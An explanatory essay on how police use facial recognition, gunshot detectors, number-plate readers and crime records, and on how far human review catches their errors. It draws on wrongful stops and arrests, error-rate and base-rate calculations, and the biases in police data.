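# Human oversight of automated police intelligence and the limits on automating police decisions

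## From sensor reading to police action

Automated public-safety intelligence is the alerts, matches, forecasts and summaries that software produces from sensor data or records to inform police action. The sensors include street cameras, microphones and number-plate readers, and the records include custody photographs, crime reports and emergency call logs. Police forces and governments usually accompany these tools with an assurance that a person, never the software alone, decides what happens to a member of the public. The value of this assurance depends on when in the process that person becomes involved and what they can still change.

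### One alert at London Bridge

On 23 February 2024 Shaun Thompson, a volunteer community worker, walked past a police camera near London Bridge station. The Metropolitan Police were running live facial recognition there, which compares passing faces in real time with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. Thompson was not on the watchlist, but his brother was, because a court had issued a warrant for the brother's arrest for breach of bail. The brother had been on bail over an allegation that he caused Thompson grievous bodily harm.

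In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, High Court judges Holgate and Farbey (2026) explain how such an alert comes about. The software finds a face in the video and turns its features into a set of numbers called a biometric template. It has already done the same with every photograph on the watchlist. Comparing two templates gives a similarity score, and if the score exceeds a pre-set match threshold, the system reports a possible match. In February 2024 the threshold was 0.6, and Thompson looked enough like his brother to score above it.

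Officers then questioned Thompson and made him prove who he was, although they doubted that he was the man on the watchlist. When he declined to give his fingerprints, they threatened him with arrest. They dropped the matter after checking what the Police National Computer held on his brother. Thompson had a picture of his passport on his phone, which confirmed his identity.

This story has five stages. First, the camera records a face (sensing). The software then uses that recording to flag a possible wanted man (inference). A person checks whether the match holds up (verification), and someone decides whether to send or direct an officer to act on it (tasking). Officers may then stop, search, arrest or detain the person flagged, or use force (coercive action). In London, the same people handle verification and tasking. Under the policy that the force adopted in September 2024, after Thompson's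 stop, trained Engagement Officers compare the two images, judge whether the match is viable and choose what to do about it.

Sensing and inference happen too quickly for anyone to change the outcome, so people shape those stages beforehand by choosing the watchlist, the place and the threshold. If a face sets off no alert, the system immediately deletes its template and blurs the face on the operator's screen. This protects the privacy of people the police have no interest in, but it also means that no one can look again at a face the software wrongly passed over. Human review of alerts can therefore remove false alerts but not recover missed matches, although an officer on the street might still recognise a wanted person unaided.

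A mistake caught at verification does the least harm, because the person walks on and never learns that anything happened. According to Holgate and Farbey, London had 12 false alerts between January and 10 October 2025, four of which led to no contact with the person. An officer can still correct the mistake after stopping someone, but by then it has already affected an innocent person. The London policy forbids treating a stop as the automatic result of an alert, but it also sets a "general expectation" that officers will engage with the person. It is firmer on arrest. An alert alone should not count as sufficient grounds for arrest, search or detention, and officers should make further enquiries first. If someone will not cooperate and an officer honestly believes that the arrest cannot wait, the officer may make the arrest first and the checks afterwards.

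The officers stopped and questioned Thompson but did not arrest him. Another London case went as far as court, if two rather imperfect accounts of it are right. In *Man hauled to court after facial recognition mistook him for someone else*, the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology, describes a roofer whom police arrested at a live deployment, held for 24 hours and took to court before he cleared his name. *IKEA-szarkának nézték az apát* (2026), in the Hungarian tabloid Bors, relays details from the Mirror of what appears to be the same case. Officers stopped Colin McMahon, 59, in Harlesden over the theft of £300 of goods from IKEA. He told them that he had been on the other side of the city. The police pointed to the same glasses, build and white shoes, but when McMahon watched the footage he saw a much thinner man with a different walk. A court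 cleared him in February 2026. On this account, nobody corrected the mistake on the street, in the police station or before the hearing, although people had a chance to do so at each stage.

### The other tools

In retrospective facial recognition, investigators take an image of a past event from CCTV, a doorbell camera or a phone and search it against photographs of people police have arrested. British forces run more than 25,000 such searches a month on the Police National Database, according to the Home Office factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025). A trained operator checks the possible matches, and an investigating officer then reviews any that the operator thinks are right.

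In officer-initiated facial recognition (the Home Office calls it "operator-initiated"), an officer uses a phone app to photograph someone who will not or cannot give a name, and the app searches police databases for the face. Unlike in a live deployment, the officer picks the person out before the software runs. Wilding and Dathan (2026), in *Police expand use of facial recognition apps*, reported that Merseyside Police had the app on 125 officers' phones in one pilot area, and that South Wales and Gwent already used it. West Midlands Police told them that it had begun to run searches "in real time" on images from officers' body-worn cameras, which brings the phone app fairly close to live recognition.

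Police also use automated systems other than face recognition. Gunshot detection systems use microphones placed across a district and software that picks out sounds resembling gunfire and estimates where they came from. Number-plate readers photograph passing vehicles, turn the plates into text and check them against a list. Many also store the readings, so police can later work out where a car has been. Weapon detection uses either scanners at an entrance or software that searches video for the shape of a gun. Crime forecasting uses past records to estimate where offences are likely or, in some systems, who is likely to be involved. Real-time crime centres are control rooms where staff watch camera feeds, alerts and records together; New York opened one in 2005. The newest tools are language models, the kind of software behind chatbots, which summarise reports and transcripts.

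The five stages do not come at the same point for all of these. A gunshot alert gives a place and time, so much of the checking happens after an officer has gone there. A forecast gives officers nothing to verify yet, because the crime has not happened. An officer who reads only a summary does not see the material that would show if it was wrong.

### In, on and over the loop

"Human in the loop" is the usual term for the person in this chain, but a person can also be "on the loop" or "over the loop", and a London deployment has all three. A person in the loop approves each decision before it takes effect. In London this is the Engagement Officer, who judges alerts and is the only one of the three well placed to prevent a stop like Thompson's. A person on the loop monitors a system that runs by itself and can intervene. This is the Silver Commander, who has tactical command on the day and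 can suspend or end the deployment. A person over the loop sets the system's aims and reviews its overall results, but not individual cases. The force's Technology Board has this role, overseeing live facial recognition as a whole.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) argues that the phrase "human in the loop" confuses information with control. A friend who keeps you in the loop gives you news without expecting you to act on it, whereas in a control loop an instruction travels back and changes what happens next. The phrase also leaves unclear whether the machine acts unless someone stops it or waits for an instruction to act, which is one of the questions the paper would ask about any system.

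A person in the process may decide, approve or merely receive the software's output. Someone who decides weighs the output against other information and can reach an answer the software never proposed. Someone who approves accepts or rejects a single proposal. A constable who hears over the radio that the system has flagged a man in a grey coat, and goes to stop him, merely receives the output and has almost no control over the process. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) makes a related distinction between prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, and the constable carries out the last of these.

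The Home Office says facial recognition "is not automated decision making", because officers and trained operators always decide whether and how to use a match. That is formally correct, but the arrest of Alvi Choudhury shows that this human decision may do little to prevent a wrongful arrest. In January 2026 Thames Valley Police arrested Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his home in Southampton for a £3,000 burglary about 100 miles away in Milton Keynes, after software matched his photograph to CCTV footage of the burglar. Eastern Eye's *UK police wrongly arrest Asian man in Southampton after facial recognition error* reports that police held him for nearly ten hours, and that he thought the man in the footage looked about ten years younger, with lighter skin and no beard. The force replied that the officers had made their own visual assessment, and that the technology "did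 initially provide intelligence, but did not determine the arrest", as quoted in Attack of the Fanboy's *AI facial recognition technology wrongly targets innocent citizen*.

According to the force, a person made the decision. But software had already selected the face that person reviewed from about 19 million because it resembled the burglar's. Checking that match seems closer to approving a decision than making one, unless the officer also uses information that the match did not supply.

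### Intelligence and evidence

Police have long distinguished intelligence, which suggests a line of enquiry, from evidence, which can support a fact in a legal decision. The Home Office describes a retrospective facial recognition (RFR) match as "only ever one piece of intelligence" within a wider investigation. In November 2026 the police inspectorate for England and Wales reported that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence", according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays the Guardian. Some also acted on possible matches without enough corroborating enquiries.

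Corroboration means support from a source that does not depend on the machine's output, and other evidence is easily mistaken for it. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026) describes the arrest of Jalil Richardson. A man in Jacksonville, Florida, bought a car that turned out to be stolen. Investigators ran footage of the seller through facial recognition, which returned Richardson as an "85 percent match". He lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina, and his time cards put him at work during the sale. The only other investigative step Reason could identify was a photo line-up shown to a witness and the witness's brother. Richardson spent 86 days in custody before prosecutors dropped the charges.

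The line-up is not a second source of evidence, as the American Civil Liberties Union explained in a lawsuit over another wrongful arrest in the same area. A falsely matched person resembles the real offender, because the software searches for resemblance. The police then place that person's photograph among photographs of people who resemble the match rather than the offender. A witness who remembers the offender well may therefore pick the innocent person. The time cards, by contrast, were independent of the software. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* offers a good test, which is to set aside the algorithm's suggestion and ask what reliable evidence would still connect the person to the offence.

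The same article says that live and retrospective searches usually serve different purposes. A live alert typically concerns a known person whom police already have grounds to seek, so officers need to establish whether the passer-by is that person. A retrospective match often gives police their first suspect, and they still need to establish whether that person had anything to do with the crime. Thompson could end his stop by showing a passport, but a passport would not have helped Choudhury or Richardson, because police knew who each man was and had wrongly connected him to the crime.

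### Thresholds, false alerts and base rates

Richardson's 85 per cent was a similarity score, not the probability that he was the seller. A similarity score measures how alike two images are under one particular method, and the threshold is the score at which someone has decided a likeness is worth reporting. Raising the threshold produces fewer false alerts, where the thing reported is not there, but more misses. The Metropolitan Police raised theirs from 0.6 to 0.62 and then 0.64 in July 2024.

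How far to trust an alert also depends on the base rate, which is how common the thing sought is among everything the system examines. Suppose that 100,000 people pass a camera and ten of them are on the watchlist. The system catches nine of the ten. It wrongly flags one in 10,000 of everybody else, which sounds excellent and comes to ten false alerts. So nine alerts out of 19 are correct, and an officer who receives one would do slightly better to bet against it. Now put 100 wanted people in the same crowd. There are 90 correct alerts and still about ten false ones, so 90 per cent are right, with exactly the same software. This share of correct alerts is the precision. With base rate $b$, a chance $h$ of catching a wanted person and a chance $f$ of flagging anyone else,

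$$\text{precision} = \frac{bh}{bh + (1-b)f}$$

An error rate is hard to interpret without knowing what it is a share of. Western Australia Police reported eight incorrect alerts from more than 905,000 scanned faces, or 0.0009 per cent, according to Eurasia Review. Those eight were also nearly 4 per cent of the 209 alerts, which is the figure an officer needs when deciding whether to stop someone.

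### The claim to test

Arguments for human oversight often start from the poor quality of the data that automated systems use. The National Policing Institute's *AI in Policing Beyond the Early Adopters* (2026), written for American police agencies, argues that data have become more abundant but not correspondingly better, with records held in incompatible systems and often incomplete or inaccurate. Current AI can also make mistakes or miss context. The institute therefore calls a human in the loop "essential" and wants outputs to "inform, not dictate" decisions. If a tool flags an area for extra patrols, commanders should consider that alongside what officers and residents know.

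The strongest form of the claim is that sensors and data are too poor to automate police decisions, now or in the foreseeable future, so people must stay involved in them. It also assumes that an officer with the same blurred image or incomplete record will notice what the software got wrong and be in a position to act on it.

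## What police sensors miss and mistake

Sensor errors make a stronger case for human involvement with some sensors than with others. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports ten false alerts in a year from more than three million faces. Chicago's Inspector General found in 2021 that police who responded to gunshot alerts recorded evidence of a gun crime about one time in eleven. An officer cannot judge from either figure alone how far to trust the next alert.

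### How cameras lose faces

Live facial recognition compares people in the street with photographs that mostly come from custody suites, where the person stands still, in even light, facing the lens. Someone walking at 1.4 metres a second moves nearly three centimetres during a fiftieth-of-a-second exposure. If the face is 60 pixels wide, that movement smears each feature across about 11 pixels. A faster shutter removes the blur but lets in less light, so the problem is worst after dark. Distance leaves fewer pixels on the face, and a camera high enough to see over a crowd captures more of people's foreheads and less of their eyes. A briefing from POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, identifies crowding and partly covered faces as further problems.

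These limits affect where and when police look. Biometric Update's *Cops made poor training wheels for AI in UK face biometrics trials* describes an early British deployment against pickpockets, who were busiest after dusk. The system needed more light, so officers ran it during the day. In another case, police put the cameras in a shopping centre half a mile from the crime hot spot because it was easier.

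A poor image can cause a live search to miss a wanted person and a retrospective search to suggest the wrong people. In a live search, a blurred face usually scores low against every photograph on the watchlist, including the person's own, so the system gives no alert. A retrospective search lists the most similar faces it can find, so an investigator with a bad picture may get a list of strangers unless a threshold cuts it short. Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* notes that police changed the threshold on the Police National Database after laboratory tests. Retrospective searches often start from CCTV images. Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) reports that these images are not accurate enough for London's live watchlist, which holds about 17,000 people.

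### Laboratory and street

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known tests of face recognition. Companies submit algorithms, and NIST runs them on millions of photographs of people whose identity it already knows. On good police photographs, the leading algorithms miss well under 1 per cent of the people they should find. But Eurasia Review rightly warns against assuming that a different kind of search will give similar results, because performance varies with the algorithm, the conditions and the demographic group.

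In video tests that NIST published in 2017, accuracy varied greatly with the setting, according to a 2020 summary by William Crumpler of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. At an airport boarding gate, where people walk towards the camera one at a time, the best algorithm recognised 94.4 per cent of them. At a sports venue, leading algorithms recognised between 36 and 87 per cent, depending on the camera's position. Algorithms have improved a great deal since then, but a badly placed camera still records the side of a person's head instead of the face.

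POST says the error rate of live facial recognition rises "by up to 9.3%" outside a testing environment. This figure probably comes from another NIST result that Crumpler reported, in which one algorithm's error rate rose from 0.1 per cent on good mugshots to 9.3 per cent on photographs taken "in the wild". If so, it comes from testing one algorithm on still photographs, and is a poor guide to the accuracy of live facial recognition from a police van in Croydon.

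The most relevant test of the software that London uses is a 2023 study by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. Its researchers put volunteers' photographs on a watchlist and had the volunteers walk past police cameras. At a threshold of 0.6 and with 10,000 people on the watchlist, the system caught 89 per cent of the volunteers and wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 6,000. With 1,000 people on the watchlist, it wrongly flagged about one in 60,000. The false-alert rate grows with the watchlist because each extra photograph is another chance for a stranger to resemble someone on it.

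At the test rate of one false alert per 6,000 faces, three million faces would have produced about 500 false alerts, but the Metropolitan Police reported ten. Street results can therefore look either better or worse than test results. The most likely reason for the difference here is that the force used a higher threshold. POST attributes the force's 2024–25 figures to a threshold of 0.6, but the force had already moved to 0.64 by then. Its headline figures include the resulting drop in false alerts but not the extra misses.

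### What one alert is worth

The precision formula is easier to use when it separates the crowd from the software. With base rate $b$, hit rate $h$ and false-alert rate $f$,

$$\frac{\text{true alerts}}{\text{false alerts}} = \frac{b}{1-b}\times\frac{h}{f}$$

The first fraction depends on who walks past, and the second on how well the system tells people apart. With the earlier figures of a 90 per cent hit rate and one false alert per 10,000 faces, the second fraction is 9,000. Precision is then about 64 per cent if 20 of 100,000 passers-by are on the watchlist, and about 15 per cent if only two are. Precision could therefore fall this much when a force moves the same van to a quieter town.

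In *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, Liang (2026) reports that British Transport Police spent £320,000 this year scanning more than 500,000 faces at London railway stations with live facial recognition. The system produced one alert, which was false. Big Brother Watch called this a "100% fail rate", but the rate of false alerts was less than one per 500,000 faces scanned, slightly lower than the Metropolitan Police's.

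Western Australia's trial, which ended on 31 October 2026, shows the same effect to a lesser degree. Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia* reports eight wrong alerts in the interim results, and the Western Australian Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* gives nine for the full five months. Essex Police, who use software from a different company, had one false alert among 61 in their early deployments, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* (2025). The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* also reports one false alert, over six months of using cameras on lampposts and other street fixtures in Croydon.

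| Deployment | Faces | Alerts | False alerts | False, share of faces | False, share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, Sept 2024–Sept 2025 | over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | 0.0003% | 0.5% |
| Croydon, Oct 2025–March 2026 | over 470,000 | not given | 1 | 0.0002% | unknown |
| British Transport Police, 2026 | over 500,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.0002% | 100% |
| Essex, Oct 2023–Feb 2025 | 383,356 | 61 | 1 | 0.0003% | 1.6% |
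| Western Australia, first three months | 905,117 | 209 | 8 | 0.0009% | 3.8% |
| Western Australia, all five months | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% |

Croydon and the railway had nearly the same error rate per face, but police made 173 arrests during the Croydon operations and none directly from the railway cameras. The two would appear equally successful if judged only by that error rate.

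The table also helps explain why alerts were less reliable in Perth than in London. Western Australia had between six and seven times as many false alerts per true alert as London did. It flagged innocent passers-by about twice as often per face, which may reflect the software, the settings or the cameras. It also had less than a third as many true alerts per face, which probably has more to do with whom police were looking for and where they parked. Essex's supplier likewise credited part of its good results to a watchlist of local suspects, which raises the first fraction in the formula without any change to the software.

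Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia proposed a further denominator, the 122 people arrested. He argued that the true error rate would emerge only when they had been to court, and that it would be 50 per cent if half were not convicted, according to Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad, Australia Occidental arrestó a 122* (2026). This mixes two kinds of mistake, because a court can acquit someone whom a camera recognised correctly. His figure would be useful for judging whether the police were seeking the right people, but of little use for judging whether the cameras could recognise them.

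### Who counted the errors

Police forces produced nearly all of these numbers about themselves. Reuters reports that officers in London determined that the ten alerts were false. A parliamentary briefing from POST repeats the total of 2,067 true alerts out of 2,077, but this is not an independent check. The Information Commissioner's Office audited the force's facial recognition in 2026, but the audit was about data protection, including matters such as training and how long police keep images, according to Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*.

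The Croydon figure has less evidence to support it. Statewatch's *England* (2026) notes that the force had not released the full evaluation and had promised the details in an annual report around October 2026. In early November, Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* noted that no 2026 edition of the report had appeared. Without the number of alerts, nobody outside the force can work out the precision. It was above 99 per cent if each of the 173 arrests followed its own correct alert, but the press release does not confirm that they did.

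It is also hard to tell whether an alert was false. Officers in London did not stop four of the ten people in the 2024–25 count. For those four, "false" means that an officer compared two pictures and decided they showed different people, so one of the four might have been a wanted person. In Essex, 61 alerts led to 57 interventions, so the force must have counted at least three alerts as correct without stopping anyone.

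A correct alert can also rest on a wrong watchlist entry. If police put an innocent man's photograph on the list and the camera recognises him, the match is correct, but he may still be held overnight. The Metropolitan Police say that nobody has been arrested because of a false alert. That could be true even if the accounts of Colin McMahon's arrest over the IKEA theft are right, provided the photograph on the watchlist was of him.

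Small numbers make it hard to tell whether errors fall evenly across racial groups. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that eight of London's ten false alerts involved black people, and that the Metropolitan Police said the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Its significance depends on what share of the people scanned were black. If half were, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about one time in 18, but if 30 per cent were, it would do so only about one time in 600. The makeup of the watchlist also matters, since a passer-by can only be mistaken for somebody on it. The force relies on National Physical Laboratory tests for its claim that the software shows no significant bias, but Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* notes that others dispute the force's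 reading of those tests.

The improvement is real despite these doubts about counting. SE Londoner, a local news site, found from the Metropolitan Police's deployment records that false alerts fell from 87.5 per cent of all alerts in 2020 to 0.56 per cent in 2025. If undercounting explained that fall, officers would have wrongly stopped hundreds of people without recording it, and campaigners would very probably have found more of them. The claim that sensors are too poor to rely on therefore no longer holds for false alerts from live facial recognition.

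### The people nobody counted

There is much less evidence on misses. A deployment record shows the number of true alerts, but not how many wanted people passed or what share of them the system detected. London's 2,067 true alerts could have come from a system that detected 90 per cent of about 2,300 wanted people, or from one that detected half of about 4,100. Because the unmatched faces are deleted, nobody can find out which. People the system misses also do not complain, whereas Thompson did.

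The railway trial produced one alert from half a million faces. Perhaps nobody on the watchlist used those stations while the cameras were running, or perhaps several did but the system missed them because they were looking at their phones. The first explanation would call for a better choice of station, and the second for a better camera or a lower threshold.

The Home Office's table for its cameras at the port of Holyhead, *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*, has columns for correct and incorrect alerts but none for people the system missed. Across 18 entries, some of them from February 2026, the cameras scanned 10,264 faces and produced two alerts, both correct. Two February entries show an arrest with no alert. Officers may have recognised someone the cameras had not flagged, stopped someone who was never on the watchlist, or filled in the table incorrectly.

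To measure misses, police have to know who is in the crowd, as the National Physical Laboratory did with its volunteers. Such tests cost money and produce no arrests. Karen Yeung and Wenlong Li compared trials in London, Wales, Berlin and Nice. Computer Weekly's *Police facial recognition trials show little evidence of benefits* reports their finding that London's trials were in effect live police operations, which judged the system by whether it led to arrests. Arrest totals don't show how many people the system missed. That number matters when choosing a threshold, because a force that hears only about false alerts has every reason to keep raising it.

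### Gunshots

Gunshot detectors find a bang by timing it. Sound travels at about 343 metres a second, so if microphone 1 hears a shot a tenth of a second before microphone 2, the gun was about 34 metres closer to microphone 1. For a shot at position $x$ and microphones at $s_1$ and $s_2$,

$$|x-s_2|-|x-s_1| = c\,(t_2-t_1)$$

where $c$ is the speed of sound and $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the arrival times. Each pair of microphones places the shot somewhere along a curve, and with three or more microphones the curves cross near the gun. The calculation assumes that the sound came in a straight line. If a building blocks the direct path and the microphone picks up an echo that has travelled 50 metres further, the sound arrives about 0.15 seconds late and the estimated position shifts. Fireworks and backfiring engines cause a different error, since they also make short, loud bangs. A silencer, or a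 shot fired indoors, may leave too little sound to detect.

SoundThinking, which sells ShotSpotter, the best-known gunshot detection system, has employees listen to the recordings before an alert reaches the police. These employees have only the same recording as the software, and both can mistake a firework behind a tower block for a gunshot.

In *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), the city's Inspector General examined 50,176 gunshot alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. Police recorded evidence of a gun-related offence in 4,556 cases, or 9.1 per cent. ShotSpotter replied that its accuracy was 97 per cent, a figure based on how many errors its customers report.

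These numbers are so far apart because most gunshot alerts end without proof either way. Officers arrive, find no casings, victim or witness, and leave. The sound may have been a firework, or a shot from a revolver, which keeps its casings. The Inspector General's figure does not count these alerts as correct. The company's figure does unless a police department reports otherwise, which officers have little basis to do when they have found nothing.

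A 2024 audit by New York City's Comptroller counted unconfirmed alerts separately. Police responded to 940 alerts in June 2023. They confirmed 122 as shootings (13 per cent), judged 47 unfounded (5 per cent) and could not confirm the other 771. If all 771 were gunfire, precision was 95 per cent, and if none was, it was 13 per cent. SoundThinking reasonably objects that a lack of evidence at the scene does not prove that nobody fired, but an officer on the way to an alert still cannot assume that precision is 95 per cent.

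Missed gunshots are easier to count than missed faces, because a shooting often leaves a victim, an emergency call or casings. New York's contract with ShotSpotter could therefore include a target for missed shootings. The Comptroller found that ShotSpotter met the target in every borough except Manhattan, but that its results looked much worse when measured against confirmed shootings alone, because the total no longer included unconfirmed alerts.

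The microphones also cover only the districts where a city installs them. Chicago's Inspector General found that some officers had begun treating frequent alerts in an area as part of their reason for stopping or searching people there. An unconfirmed alert could therefore affect someone who was not near it. Chicago has since stopped using the system. Both audits were of software that is now several years old, so current error rates may differ.

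### Number plates

A plate reader finds the plate in an image, separates its characters, identifies each one and checks the result against a list of wanted vehicles, which American police call a hot list. Dirt, glare, a steep angle or a decorative frame can make the software read an 8 as a B or a 3 as a 7. Software that reads each character correctly 99 per cent of the time gets all seven characters of a plate right only about 93 per cent of the time.

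Most plate misreadings do no harm, because the wrong number is not on the wanted list either. But wanted cars are rare, so the few misreadings that match the list can make up a large share of the alerts. Jason Potts, a police officer who ran a randomised trial of plate readers in Vallejo, California, reported in 2018 that more than a third of the hits were misreads.

In San Francisco in 2009, a license plate reader on a patrol car misread a 3 on Denise Green's plate as a 7. The resulting number belonged to a stolen GMC truck. Green was driving a Lexus, but officers held her at gunpoint before anyone properly compared the plates. A human check can add information that the plate reader did not use, in this case a correct reading of the plate or the make of the car.

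A correct plate reading can still lead police to the wrong vehicle. In Aurora, Colorado, in 2020, officers ordered Brittney Gilliam and four children out of their car at gunpoint because its plate number matched that of a stolen motorcycle registered in Montana. American states issue plates independently, so the same number can exist in several states, and a system that ignores the state will confuse the vehicles. Criminals who copy another car's plate create a similar problem on purpose.

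Hot lists also go out of date. In 2018 deputies in California stopped Brian Hofer, who chaired Oakland's privacy commission, at gunpoint in a hired car that had once been reported stolen. Police had already recovered the car, but the list still showed it as missing. The deputies could have discovered the mistake only by calling the agency that had made the report or checking its current records. A better camera or a careful comparison of the plate with the alert would not have revealed it.

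### Weapons on camera

Software that looks for guns in video is trained on many labelled pictures, and it marks any part of a new image that looks similar enough to a gun. A standard high-definition camera that covers a corridor or yard 20 metres wide has 96 pixels for each metre, so a 20-centimetre pistol is only about 19 pixels long. At that size, an umbrella handle or a dark phone can look much the same. In 2025, a crisp packet set off a gun alert in Baltimore County. The software also misses guns hidden under coats, because the camera can't see them.

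In January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot and killed another student in the cafeteria. Gun-detection software on the school's cameras did not detect the weapon. The school district said the gunman was too far from the cameras for them to get a clear view of the gun. Even software that works well on clear images would have missed it.

Independent field data on these camera systems are scarce, but New York police tested a related product, the walk-through scanner, at subway stations for a month in 2024. It made 2,749 scans, found 12 knives and no guns, and gave 118 false alerts. False alerts occurred on only about 4 per cent of scans but made up 91 per cent of all alerts. The base rate is even lower for cameras in schools, because on almost every day nobody there is carrying a gun, and on those days every alert is false.

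## What police records leave out and distort

Some sensor errors end up in police records. In Plainfield, New Jersey, police filed gunshot-detector alerts in the same category as kidnapping, illegal dumping and drinking in public, according to The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023). A later count of crimes in that category would probably have included some fireworks that the detectors mistook for gunshots.

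Better microphones would help with that, but most faults in records have nothing to do with equipment. A crime enters the records only if someone reports it or an officer comes across it, and if the police then write it down as a crime. Let $C$ be the number of crimes in a district, $q$ the chance that any one of them gets into the records, and $R$ the number recorded. For districts A and B,

$$\frac{R_A}{R_B} = \frac{C_A}{C_B}\times\frac{q_A}{q_B}$$

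Police records include only the burglaries that police learn about. Suppose that districts A and B each have 1,000 burglaries a year, and that residents report 60 per cent of them in A and 30 per cent in B. A would then appear to have twice as much burglary as B. Ten more years of records would give a more precise estimate of that ratio, but it would still be wrong. An officer can usually see that a camera image is blurred, but can't tell from a table of recorded burglaries that some are missing.

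### Crimes that nobody reports

Fewer than half of violent and property crimes in the United States were reported to the police in 2022, according to official figures quoted in The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023). Such estimates come from surveys that ask people whether they have been victims of crime. These surveys measure national crime fairly well, but are rarely large enough to show how much crime is missing from police records in a single neighbourhood.

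Whether people report a crime depends partly on what they think of the police. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) cites research finding that reporting depended more on whether residents believed the police were just and legitimate than on whether they believed the police were effective. The police then decide what to record. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites research finding that police in Kensington tended to accept complaints from middle-class residents and reject those from white working-class residents, and that people in racially mixed areas were less willing to complain.

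One study found that people in poorer neighbourhoods were less inclined to report crime, but a 2012 US government survey found that black, Latino and lower-income victims were more likely to report than white and richer victims. A force therefore can't correct its records for unreported crime by simply adding crimes to its poorest districts.

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) summarises a simulation of Bogotá in which Akpinar and colleagues tested how unreported crime affects forecasts. They generated artificial crimes across the city, removed those that victims would not have reported, and gave the rest to two forecasting models. Both models predicted too few hot spots in districts where people seldom report crime, regardless of how much crime occurred there. Officers cannot catch this error by checking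 a forecast, because the missed places do not appear in it.

*Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes looking for suspicious gaps by comparing a district's reporting pattern with those of similar districts. An unusual pattern is a reason to investigate, though the paper notes that it does not show how much crime is missing.

### Crimes that police go looking for

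Victims and witnesses make about 80 per cent of crime reports, and police at the scene make only about 6 per cent. But people rarely report their own drug use, so records of drug possession depend heavily on where officers search.

*To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) compared drug arrests in Oakland, California, in 2010 with an independent estimate of drug use. The estimate applied rates of use from a national health survey to a simulated population with the same mix of people as the city. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly, but arrests were concentrated around West Oakland and International Boulevard, two largely non-white and low-income areas with about 200 times as many drug arrests as places outside them.

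The comparison places drug users at their homes, although many may buy or use drugs elsewhere. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group, where Lum worked, responds in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65 per cent of the recorded incidents were for possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. The method is still crude, but even a large error would be unlikely to explain all of a 200-to-one gap.

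### Wrong and outdated entries

In 2004 an investigator in Coffee County, Alabama, asked whether there was a warrant for Bennie Dean Herring. A neighbouring county's computer showed one, so officers arrested Herring and found drugs and a pistol. Meanwhile, a clerk could not find the paper warrant, because a court had recalled it five months earlier. She rang back within about 15 minutes, but officers had already arrested him. In *Herring v. United States* (2009) the Supreme Court still allowed prosecutors to use the drugs and pistol as evidence.

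The clerk corrected the record by consulting a source outside the database. The same kind of check would have helped Brian Hofer, whose hired car was still on a hot list after police had recovered it. In both cases an officer could have made this check before using force or making an arrest, with only a few minutes' delay.

Entries in gang databases are harder to check because they often record an officer's opinion. California's State Auditor examined a shared database called CalGang in 2016 and found 42 people who, according to their records, were under one year old when police entered them, 28 of them for "admitting to being gang members". The dates were presumably mistyped. The auditor also reviewed 100 people's entries and found that police lacked adequate grounds for including 13 of them. More than 600 people had deletion dates beyond the five-year limit, many of them over a century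 away.

A simple computer check would catch the infants but not an adult whom an officer had listed because of his clothes and friends. A constable who sees "gang member" on a screen during a traffic stop has no quick way to find out why the person was listed.

### Photographs that should have been deleted

Police can hold an accurate record that they should no longer have. British forces photograph people they arrest, including many who are never charged or are later acquitted. The High Court ruled in 2012 that the way police kept these custody images was unlawful, partly because they treated unconvicted people the same as convicted ones. According to Computer Weekly, the biometrics commissioner's report for 2023–24 found that forces were still keeping and using images of people they had arrested but never charged.

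In 2026 the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, again reported in *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* that forces held images they should have deleted under existing rules. Some of these "remained available for facial recognition searches", as quoted in LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*. The inspectorate gave no number in its announcement. Big Brother Watch says police unlawfully hold millions of images, while a former biometrics commissioner put the number of innocent people's pictures in the hundreds of thousands.

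Forces say that old computer systems make them delete custody images one at a time. The Police National Database does not link a custody image to the record of the case, so staff can't search it for everyone a court acquitted. People may ask the police to delete their picture, but *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases* (Wilding and Milmo, 2023) reported that forces received fewer than an estimated 5,300 such requests a year. At that rate, requests alone would take nearly 40 years to clear even 200,000 images.

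Keeping these pictures raises the risk of a false match, just as lengthening a watchlist does. The risk falls on people whom police have arrested, so uneven enforcement also affects who can be falsely matched. The officer who reviews a match compares two faces and cannot tell from the pictures that one of them should have been deleted.

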